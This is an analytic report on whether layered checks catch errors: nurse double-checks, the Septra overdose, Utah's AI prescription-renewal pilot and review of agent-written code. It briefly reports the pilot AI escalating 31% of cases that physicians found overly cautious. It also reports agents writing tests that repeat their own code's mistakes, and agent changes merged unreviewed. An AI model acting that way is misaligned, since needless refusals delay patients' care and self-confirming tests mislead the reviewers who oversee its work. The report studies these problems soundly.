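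People may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* lists this diffusion of responsibility among the known problems with having two nurses check a drug. The first checker may rely on the second to catch any slip, and the second may assume the first has already done the hard part.

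People checking a machine's output are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept it with too little scrutiny. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. People may follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it, or they may fail to act because the software didn't prompt them.

The clearest experimental estimate of the effect comes from Dratsch and colleagues, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy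 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These figures probably don't carry over directly to hospitals. The AI was simulated, and hospitals would soon stop using a system that was wrong on 30% of scans, though radiologists might trust a system even more if it were seldom wrong. But the experiment shows why automation bias is a particular problem for layers of checking. A wrong suggestion pulls every checker who sees it towards the same wrong answer, so a second radiologist adds more by reading the scan before seeing the suggestion.

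Other studies support this, with one partial exception. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. It also cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Asking the author is one way to verify an output, so having no author to ask might make automation bias worse, though this is only an inference.

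The exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients. The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments and found none. A computer classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the comparison covered the notes as a whole and didn't single out cases where the chatbot was wrong, so it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

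The layers also share a weakness when there is no author to ask. Suppose a pharmacist, a ward pharmacist and a nurse would all settle a serious doubt by calling the same doctor. A manager who replaces that doctor with software weakens all three checks with one decision. In Reason's terms, this is a latent condition. A fourth checker who would have called the same doctor has the same weakness, and so does an AI system that checks another AI's output from the same record.

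### What studies of double-checking found

Hospitals have long used double-checks for risky medicines, in which two nurses verify the main details of the patient and the drug before one of them gives it. If layers of checking worked as they do in the invented example, a second nurse would cut errors sharply.

The measured effect of a second check is much smaller. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two, a fall of 29%. An independent second check that stopped 60% of the remaining errors would have brought the rate down to about 1.2. A second nurse had to check more than 1,100 medicines to prevent one error, and the researchers doubted that such a small effect was clinically important.

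A hospital in the Australian state of Victoria removed a layer of checking by letting one registered nurse check medicines that had previously needed two. Staff reported four administration errors in seven months of single-checking and five in the same months of the previous year. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* notes that the difference was not significant and that the researchers did not report how large a study they would have needed to detect one. With so few errors, even a substantial effect could have gone undetected. The counts also came from incident reports, which leave out errors that nobody noticed.

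One result from intensive care is more favourable. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that doses were omitted in 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions, and that double-checking lowered the risk of omission by 30%. A second nurse should be good at finding missed doses, because they leave a visible gap on the chart.

The same paper cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review didn't define an independent double-check or didn't measure whether nurses carried one out. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* goes further, citing a review by Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking is not effective, though it too mentions the poor reporting of what nurses did. This stronger conclusion doesn't seem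 justified, because if nobody knows how often the second check happened, a weak result could mean that double-checking doesn't work or that nurses weren't really doing it.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff simulated giving an opioid, with errors planted for them to find. They found or avoided a median of 6 out of 8 hazards, but carried out a median of only 1 of the 7 steps in the double-check. Only 48% checked the dose, which was the most common step.

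*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists several reasons why nurses skip double-checks, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a feeling that the check is unnecessary. It also warns that a completed form may hide a "primed" check, in which the second nurse confirms the first nurse's result instead of working it out independently. A form with two signatures can therefore represent little more than one person's work.

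Better compliance would help with the errors that a double-check can catch. But the two nurses mainly compare the drug in hand with the order, so even a perfect double-check would miss that the doctor ordered hydralazine but meant hydroxyzine.

### The Septra overdose

In 2013 a boy at a University of California, San Francisco hospital swallowed 38½ tablets of an antibiotic, although several people and machines had handled the order. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. The order's responsible author was available throughout, and a checker had contacted them about the dose.

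The patient, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, had come in for a colonoscopy and was due to take a single dose of Septra that evening. A resident, a doctor still in training, ordered it. According to The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, the pharmacist told the resident to correct the order to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. The resident entered 160, but the unit had defaulted to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight, about 38½ kilograms, and produced an order for 38½ tablets.

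The pharmacist and the resident both had the right dose in mind, but the pharmacist's message settled only the number, and the mistake was in the unit that the software attached to it. The overdose also arose while the resident was making the change the pharmacist had requested. A check can therefore create a new chance for error, and someone then has to check the correction as carefully as the original order.

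The pharmacist had the opportunity to do so, and the software displayed warnings. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2015) reports Wachter's explanation that the physician who reconfirmed the order, the pharmacist who processed it and the nurse all saw what they expected to see. The number was right, and they missed that the unit was wrong. The pharmacist understandably didn't ask again, because the order appeared to answer the question the pharmacist had just raised. Wachter added that a handwritten order would have given only the drug, the number of pills and how often to take them. It is hard to imagine a doctor writing "38½ tablets" by hand without stopping.

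ALiEM's *Book club digital doctor* lists a technician, a pharmacist, a robot and a nurse among the checkpoints that the order passed. The robot counted out and packed the tablets. Skeptical Scalpel (2015), in *The downsides of automating health care*, observes that a human pharmacist counting them might have questioned the number. The robot was accurate, but it could only make the packets match the order, which was wrong.

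The last checker was Brooke Levitt, a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward other than her own. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), the dose seemed high to her and she thought of asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first pill instead, and the system confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research program, which would have explained an unusual dose.

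Levitt doubted whether the order was right. The barcode scan seemed to settle her doubt, but it could show only that the pills matched the order. MDedge's *Potential dangers using technology healthcare* describes the same reliance among all the staff involved, who carried out the order because the electronic record gave that dose. Levitt later told Wachter that she had thought at the bedside, "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills". WGBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016) reports that she then began to cry. Hours after taking the tablets, the boy had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

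Almost any pharmacist or doctor, not just the resident, would have told Levitt to stop if they had heard "38½ tablets of Septra", and they could have done so even if an AI had written the order. She noticed the error but didn't resolve it, because the person she thought of asking was busy and the scanner's result immediately reassured her. Another approval before the order reached her would probably have reassured her further, unless the approver had asked why there were so many tablets.

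## What can a pharmacist do with a prescription renewed by an AI?

In January 2026, Utah launched a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. A pharmacist who doubts a renewal can question the patient, refuse to dispense, or call a physician who works for Doctronic. In the first phase of the trial, a physician approves every renewal before a pharmacy receives it. In the later phases, the physician who takes the call may be seeing the case for the first time. If so, the physician could make a new decision but could not explain the original one.

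The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft" in the title, state officials and Doctronic's chief executive signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months, and the state may extend it once for up to 12 more. During that time, the state does not enforce certain licensing rules against the company, which reports its results every month.

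### One renewal, step by step

Doctronic may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, none of them controlled. Both hydralazine and hydroxyzine are on the list. Suppose a doctor meant to prescribe hydroxyzine for itching but ordered hydralazine, and the patient now wants a renewal.

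The patient creates an account, and Doctronic must tell them that they are dealing with an AI and can complain to the state. An outside service verifies the patient's identity. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and matches the name. The system checks Surescripts, a network with records of the patient's prescriptions, for anything more recent. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it must pass the case to a provider licensed in Utah. *Escalation* means passing a doubtful case to a human with authority to decide it.

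The mistaken hydralazine order would pass all of these checks. The label and the Surescripts record both show hydralazine because both come from the same wrong order, a problem like that of the copied figure in the digoxin case.

The AI then interviews the patient about the drug's name and dose, the condition it treats, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, allergies and symptoms. The interview could reveal the error. If the patient says the drug is for itching, the answer conflicts with the drug, and the agreement requires escalation when the system detects conflicting information. The pharmacist who filled the original prescription may never have been told what the drug was for.

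If the patient's answers fit clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to the pharmacy of the patient's choice. The law firm Dinsmore puts the charge at $4 in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Doctronic must clearly tell the pharmacist that the renewal comes from an AI system, but the agreement doesn't require it to send the patient's answers or the reason for the drug. The pharmacist therefore has to ask again at the counter to learn that this patient takes hydralazine for itching.

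Renewals can also introduce a different intent error, continuing a drug that the patient's doctor meant to stop. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its May 2026 memorandum that a doctor may have stopped, replaced or adjusted a drug at a recent visit while the old prescription still looks active in the dispensing data. The patient's own doctor is a responsible author to ask in this case, but has no part in the renewal. David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, points out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that this doctor wouldn't know about the renewal without actively looking.

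A pharmacist who suspects this kind of error should probably call the patient's own doctor first. The agreement gives pharmacists a line only to Doctronic's physicians, who know what the patient's doctor planned only if it is in a record they can see.

### The three phases of review

For the first 250 patients (phase one), a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients (phase two), a physician reviews every decision, but only afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

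Some published accounts differ on how many renewals physicians review. The figure to rely on is the signed agreement's total of 250 patients. Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, also gives 250 patients. Dinsmore describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random checks of about 10%, but the agreement has no quota for each class. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the number could change. However, in April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) described the same sequence of reviews, without repeating the numbers.

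The difference matters because the list has 192 drugs in nine classes. A quota of 250 for each class would mean 2,250 reviews before prescriptions are issued. With 250 patients in total, there is little more than one patient per drug. Patients can renew several drugs, but most of the reviewed renewals will be for common ones, so some drugs may leave phase one without a physician having reviewed any of their renewals.

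Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. That conflicts with the agreement and with the state's April letter, which requires a clinician to review each prescription soon after it is issued.

Utah plans to let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor, and *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes the state as already doing so. But this had not yet started when Fierce Healthcare reported on the pilot seven months into the partnership, because the pilot was still in phase one. Phase two can begin only after the pilot reaches 250 patients and the state has evidence of consistent safety.

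### What the first results measure

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new lab work. Press reports give two figures for physicians' agreement with the recommended renewals, 91% and 97%, which are both correct but measure different things.

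The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend 72 renewals. The first physician would agree with about 66 and want more information about 6 or 7. The second would accept about 4 of those as they stood, leaving about 2 that neither physician would be ready to approve.

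The 91% is the better guide to how often a single physician would have approved the renewal. The 97% could not be lower than that, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved cases, they might have questioned some of those. In its *Healthcare AI* slides, the State of Utah tells its medical board that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. To test that properly, two physicians would have to review the same cases independently, including the ones that looked fine.

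Both figures measure agreement between physicians and the AI, based on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a drug and the AI didn't find it, the physician might approve the renewal for the same reason the AI did. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. If phase one has stayed within its limit, the results come from at most 250 patients.

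Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions to escalate a case and considered the other 31% overly cautious. The state called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would spare some patients a delay, but it could let through some cases that physicians thought the AI was right to escalate.

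Doctronic also rated the risk in the cases where its physicians disagreed with the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that none was rated higher than "minor-to-moderate" and that it had heard of no serious safety incident after about three months. This is mildly reassuring, but physicians were stopping doubtful renewals at that stage, so the absence of harm doesn't show what would have happened without them.

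### The pharmacist as the remaining check

In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before a pharmacist receives it, so phase one can't test how well pharmacists would catch the AI's errors. In phase two, the pharmacist is the last professional to see a renewal before the patient takes the drug. The physician reviews it "soon after", when the patient may already have collected a 90-day supply.

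Many of the doubtful cases would also be hard for a pharmacist to spot. Phase-one physicians sometimes wanted a laboratory result, which a community pharmacist often can't see. Pharmacists in Chiba rarely raised such results until the hospital printed them on prescriptions. A pharmacist in Utah who receives only the drug, the dose and a notice that an AI renewed it is more like the Chiba pharmacists before that change.

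Pharmacists have some information that the AI lacks. Nau notes that they know what else they have dispensed to the patient and, unlike Doctronic's system, can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. But a pharmacist needs time to do this and a reason to think of it.

Under the agreement, the rate at which pharmacists escalate renewals becomes a benchmark only from phase two, and the results in Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget don't include it. The state's page mentions only that some pharmacists found the service convenient when a patient needed a prescription reauthorized.

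Even when the state has a figure, it will be hard to interpret. Pharmacists in the studies from Qatar, Norway and Newfoundland questioned roughly 1% of prescriptions. At that rate, 1,000 renewals in phase two would produce about ten escalations. If there were 15 instead, chance could easily explain the difference. A low number could mean that the AI made few errors, or that pharmacists noticed few of them.

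Phase three relies on sampling. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are wrong. A random 5% sample would contain at least one of the ten in about 40% of months, and a 10% sample in about 65%. Sampling can reveal a common fault over time, but it won't protect most of the patients affected in the meantime. Doctronic also promises that another AI will review every patient interaction, but an AI that reads the same conversation can't find out what the patient didn't mention.

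### Who answers the pharmacist's call

Pharmacists "retain full authority to escalate any renewal", according to the agreement from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic must give them a direct way to contact its physicians, who are licensed in Utah and trained in the program. Such direct contact is better than what many pharmacists have now, given how often Irish pharmacists received no reply to their emails.

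Section 15(D) of the same agreement makes it less clear what the physician will be able to explain. The state won't discipline a Doctronic provider who takes part in a renewal "solely by being the named prescriber" and does not "interact directly with a patient or other health care provider". The protection covers only certain licensing and professional conduct rules, and injured patients can still sue. Still, the state's plan provides for a physician who is the prescription's author in name only. Nau expects the AI to decide alone in the later phases, with a Doctronic physician still listed as the prescriber.

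A pharmacist is a health care provider, so on a plain reading, a named prescriber who discusses a renewal with a pharmacist no longer meets the second condition for protection. This doesn't contradict the pharmacist's right to reach a Doctronic physician, because that physician need not be the one named on the prescription. But the pharmacist may see one name on the prescription and speak to someone else, when neither of them made the decision.

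This arrangement has a reasonable justification. Someone who only lends their name to a renewal did not choose the treatment, so disciplining them as if they had might be unfair. A physician who talks to the pharmacist and decides what to do is practicing ordinary medicine and should be accountable for the decision. However, the arrangement gives the named physician a reason to let a colleague take the pharmacist's call.

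How much a physician can explain to a pharmacist who calls depends on the phase. In phase one, a physician has already reviewed the case and can explain why they approved it, if the call reaches that physician. In phase two, the pharmacist may call before the review. In phase three, at least 90% of renewals get no routine review, so the physician will usually have to open the file and make their own decision.

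Often the pharmacist only needs a new decision from a physician. If a patient renewing lisinopril has very low blood pressure, the physician can stop the drug without knowing why the AI renewed it. The AI's reasons matter more when the pharmacist can't tell whether it took something into account. Suppose a patient picks up apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and the pharmacist sees that the patient recently bought naproxen, a painkiller that adds to the risk of bleeding. Either the AI took the naproxen into account and approved the combination, or the patient never mentioned it.

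A good log could settle that question. In the agreement, Doctronic promises to log every decision point and make it available for review. If the log shows that the patient reported no painkillers, the physician knows that the renewal rested on incomplete information. If it shows that the AI considered naproxen, the physician can judge the recorded reason, although it is harder to tell whether that reason produced the decision. With such a log, the Doctronic physician would be better placed than the covering doctors in Birmingham, who often couldn't find out why a colleague had changed an order.

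However, the agreement doesn't give pharmacists access to the logs or set a deadline for a physician to consult them. It also exempts the AI from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, so the patient may not be able to bring the answer to the pharmacy either. The pharmacist depends on the physician to open the log and read the relevant part over the phone.

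### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses safely, and look for side effects and new interactions. Without that review, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

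The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, pointing out that physicians were reviewing every renewal in phase one and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. It invited the board to help examine the data but reminded members that their role is advisory. Fierce Healthcare reports that the office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

The reply is a good defense of phase one, but a much weaker answer to the board's objection to an AI that approves renewals by itself, which is the purpose of the later phases. In a June letter about the pilot, the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, also opposed letting an AI approve renewals without a physician's review and accountability at the time of the decision.

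The board's standard is also stricter than much of ordinary practice. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes covering clinicians who work through queues of refill requests with limited attention to each patient's recent tests, though it admits that precise national data are scarce. It also cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are linked to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. If the alternative to an AI renewal is a hurried approval or a gap in treatment, the AI might do better. The phase-one results don't test this, because they compare the AI with Doctronic's reviewers rather than with the care patients would otherwise get.

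### Health records, riskier drugs and liability

The memorandum mainly concerns whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's health record before renewing a prescription. A Surescripts record covers the drugs a patient has received, while a full health record can also include test results, diagnoses, allergies and doctors' notes. The office considered requiring either the full record or a free telehealth visit, but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of them. Patients who declined both could still get their renewal after giving a reason.

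The office worried that a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also argued that the list of drugs already leaves out those for which a full record matters most. The second argument is weak. The office says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but in the same memorandum it proposes requiring laboratory tests to renew several drugs on the list. It also names kidney function tests as relevant to metformin, which is also on the list.

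Under the proposed rules for riskier drugs, Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For apixaban and two other drugs that prevent clots, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, interacting medicines and planned procedures, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would need to see a physician at about day 90. The AI could never renew a short course of steroids by itself. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a recent blood test on file.

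Rules like these could help pharmacists more than a general right to escalate. A pharmacist who knew about the 30-day limit could see that a first 90-day supply of apixaban broke it, without asking anyone to explain the prescription. The state's slides for the medical board list one drug removed and procedures clarified for others. They don't show whether anyone has sent the new procedures to pharmacies.

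The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service. In them, the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor-patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for claims about renewals. The slides list updated terms on liability among the changes to the pilot.

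Experts disagree about how clear Doctronic's responsibility is. Nau told Drug Topics that the company had accepted liability for problems the AI causes. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, thinks the contract is unclear about who is accountable if an error injures a patient, according to TechTarget. This matters to pharmacies because an injured patient who can't recover much from Doctronic may have more reason to sue the pharmacy that dispensed the drug.

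### The pharmacist's own legal duties

The agreement lets Doctronic authorize renewals to a licensed pharmacist, but it waives none of the pharmacist's duties. The state's promises not to enforce its rules cover Doctronic's use of the AI and providers who work for the company, but not pharmacists at independent pharmacies or chains. It is safest to assume that pharmacists must check an AI renewal as carefully as any other prescription, and can refuse it.

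It is still unsettled how some of those duties apply. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asks what happens to a pharmacist's "corresponding responsibility" when an AI makes the decision. This is the pharmacist's own duty to judge whether a prescription is legitimate, alongside the prescriber's duty to issue it properly. Federal rules apply it to controlled drugs, which the pilot excludes, but pharmacists have similar duties under state law. Quarles also asks whether a pharmacy in another state should treat a transferred AI renewal differently.

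A rule like California's, which requires a pharmacist to call the prescriber about an ambiguous prescription, is also hard to apply to an AI renewal. The pharmacist would look up the physician named on the renewal, but in phase three that physician may know nothing about the case. Calling another Doctronic physician might still serve the rule's purpose.

Utah can't waive federal law, and the agreement leaves Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. This signal makes federal action against the pilot less likely for now, but it doesn't mean the FDA has found the system safe, and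 a pharmacist can't rely on it as approval.

Pharmacy regulators seem to have taken up the subject late. The Utah State Board of Pharmacy (2026) had Doctronic on its agenda for February 24, seven weeks after the launch. Nau expects that the boards of medicine and pharmacy will have to write rules for AI prescribing once the pilot ends. The boards may need those rules soon, because Doctronic is no longer the only company involved. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists three more pilots, run by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

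States could also let pharmacists make more of these renewals themselves. Healthesystems notes that pharmacists have sought similar authority for years without success, and asks whether states are trusting AI with decisions they withhold from qualified professionals. Nau argues that pharmacists should have at least as much power to renew as an AI that has less information about the patient. Utah already lets pharmacists provide emergency refills. A pharmacist who renewed a prescription would be its responsible author, and a nurse or doctor with a question could call them.

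## What do code reviewers do when an agent wrote the change?

Many programmers have reviewed agents' work since 2025, whereas few pharmacists have yet received a decision from an AI system. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that within two months of its release, OpenAI's Codex agent alone had opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code. Much of the record is public, so researchers can compare what reviewers say they do with what they did.

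A code review starts when the author submits a pull request with a short description. Reviewers look at the *diff*, which shows the lines the change adds and removes, and comment on single lines or on the whole change. The author answers or uploads a new version, and this continues until someone merges the change into the project or closes it unmerged. Developers review code mainly to find defects. But Bacchelli and Bird's study of reviews at Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, found that reviews were less about defects than expected, and that understanding the change was the key part of the work.

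### What reviewers need to know

Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018), in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, collected 900 discussions that began with a reviewer's question, 300 from each of three large open-source projects. They sorted the questions into seven information needs. Reviewers wanted to know:

- whether a different solution would work as well or better
- whether they had understood the change correctly
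- why the author had made the change, or had made it in this way
- how the surrounding code behaves
- whether the change, or part of it, is necessary
- who has the specialized knowledge to fix a problem the reviewer has noticed
- whether the author should split the change into smaller ones

Questions about alternative solutions were by far the most common, followed by questions about understanding.

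A reviewer could answer some of these questions without the author by reading more code. In one discussion, a reviewer thought part of a change was unrelated to the rest and asked whether it belonged in a separate change. The author replied that the rest of the change needed that part to record the options for a deletion. The reviewer could have found that out by tracing the code, though more slowly.

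Recovering the author's reasons is much harder. One reviewer described getting changes explained only as "Yes, fix these things", so he had to ask whether anything had been broken. Even answering a question about an alternative solution may depend on the author's memory, because the author may have tried it and found that it failed.

The reviewers whom Pascarella and colleagues interviewed usually asked the author when they lacked information about a change. One said that authors are "forced to answer you". A developer at a software company said he simply goes to the colleague who wrote the change. Replies took longer in the open-source projects, whose members live in different time zones, but the median wait was under seven hours for almost every kind of information reviewers needed.

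About 18% of the discussions had no reply. Some of the unanswered questions were still effective, because authors often adopted a suggested alternative without writing back. An agent can do the same, but new code doesn't help a reviewer who wants to know why the author chose the old code.

Like the counts of pharmacists' queries, these discussions don't show how many errors checkers would miss if they couldn't ask.

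### The theory of lost intent

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University propose an account of what happens to a code review when nobody can give the reasons for a change. They gathered 38,709 web articles and Reddit discussions and used an AI model to label the claims in a random sample of 3,100. They then used those labels to build, largely by hand, a causal map of 26 factors and 67 links between them.

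One factor is lost intent. AI-written code arrives without design reasons, because no human formed them, and reviewers have no one to ask. The theory predicts three effects. Review becomes slower, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the intent before checking the code against it. It also becomes less effective, even with full effort, because the reviewer has no standard for judging the code. Finally, reviewers lose motivation, because looking for reasons that nobody can recover is draining. One practitioner called reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-written code after the fact "miserable".

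The claim about effectiveness matters most for catching intent errors, such as when an agent writes code that deletes idle accounts after 30 days but the developer wanted 90.

The theory may overstate how much is lost, though. If a developer told the agent to use 90 days, the reviewer can find that intent by asking the developer or reading the request. Intent is missing only for choices the agent made itself, such as picking 30 when nobody had mentioned a number.

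The theory includes several other pressures that act at the same time. Agents produce more code than reviewers have time to read carefully, and the code looks polished, which makes reviewers less wary. Distrust of AI, however, makes them read more closely. If reviewers missed more defects in agents' code, it would be hard to tell how much of that came from lost intent and how much from the volume of code.

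Agarwal and colleagues propose all this as a theory of what practitioners report and argue, and have not tested it. Their sources over-represent vocal early adopters and include companies promoting their own products, and AI may have written some of the posts. A claim repeated in many posts could reflect wide experience or just a popular opinion. The theory is still useful because its claims are specific enough to test.

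### What reviewers say they do

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they review human-written and AI-written pull requests. Nearly four in five had reviewed at least ten AI-written ones. Each person answered matching questions about both kinds, and 64.9% said they start with less trust in AI-written code. The table lists some of the other answers and the share of respondents who chose each.

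| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification about difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because of their own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
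| Block approval while a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Pause the review over unclear ownership | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers report asking fewer questions about AI-written code and doing more of the work themselves. Half would still ask for clarification, but they would ask the person who prompted the agent, who may not know why the agent made a particular choice. Reviewers use about as many kinds of checks on AI-written code (an average of 2.9) as on human-written code (3.0), so they seem to be replacing questions with other checks.

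Reviewers run tests more often when an agent wrote the change, but they are less willing to treat passing tests as a reason to approve it. This is reasonable, because an agent often writes the tests along with the code, and the same mistake can end up in both. If it wrongly writes 30 days in the code, it will probably write 30 days in the test too, and the test will pass. Rahman and colleagues point out this danger, though their survey doesn't show that agents' tests are worse than people's.

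More than half of the respondents rely on their own reasoning instead. This is a sensible way to find out what the code does in the critical cases, and it needs no author. But reviewers can't find an intent error this way unless they know from another source what the developer wanted. One respondent wrote that "with AI-generated code there's no author intent to appeal to" and that they had to work out anything odd for themselves.

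On the question about remaining doubt, 43.9% of respondents said they would hold up an AI-written change that was probably not wrong but that they couldn't verify in the time available. Holding up a change usually does less harm than withholding a medicine, but the project has to wait for it, and someone still has to resolve the doubt.

Unclear ownership was the only listed reason for stopping a review that was clearly more common for AI-written code than for human-written code. Weak tests, for example, were about as likely to stop a review of either (46.9% for AI-written code and 47.7% for human-written code). Asked what they would most like to see before starting a review, 33.9% of respondents chose a statement that someone can explain and maintain the change when it was AI-written, compared with 16.3% when it was human-written. The share who wanted the name of a maintenance owner was about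 the same for both. Respondents apparently want to know that someone understands the change, which a name alone doesn't tell them.

Reviewers' most common complaint is that the agent lacks knowledge of the project, which a human author new to the project might lack too. Of the 158 people who described AI-written changes as harder to approve, 64 mentioned this, 47 mentioned unclear intent and 47 mentioned the lack of an accountable person. One answer could count under several headings.

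Respondents described their own behavior, and the survey's design may exaggerate the contrast. The question about human-written code always came first, with the AI version on the same page, so respondents could guess that the researchers were looking for a difference. Even so, about half gave the same main reason for approving both kinds of change.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) add in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that reviewers don't reject AI-written changes outright, but expect a limited scope, good evidence and a person who responds. The paper appears to draw on the same 239 people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

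### What happens on GitHub

Reviewers were cautious in the survey, but in practice many agent-written changes were, for a while, merged unread. Agarwal and colleagues traced the pull requests of 2,860 public GitHub projects that had received work from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the share for human-written changes, which had stayed at about 14%.

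The survey may be consistent with the early figures. Respondents described what they do when they review a change and still have doubts, so their answers don't cover changes merged unread. The unread changes also came mostly from a minority of projects. In the median project, people reviewed nearly all agent-written changes throughout the period. Projects that skipped reviews seem to have been selective, since they left 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

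A review in these figures may just mean that the developer who ran the agent looked over its work. In the average project, that developer was the only human to examine 40.1% of merged agent-written changes. The author was the only human to examine 21.5% of human-written ones. Someone else took part in reviewing 25.4% of the agent-written changes and 48.0% of the human-written ones, and the rest had no human review. (These averages cover the whole period and count every project equally, so they don't match the monthly figures above.)

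Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent-written changes had independent human review, compared with 48.0% of human-written changes. If the agent is only a tool, the developer was reviewing their own work, and the figure for agent-written changes drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

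Developers know what they asked the agent for, so they can easily notice that it used 30 days instead of 90, but they would have trouble noticing that 90 was the wrong number to ask for. A second person might also ask why the agent did something, and the developer would find out whether they could explain it. No second person took part in 40.1% of the changes.

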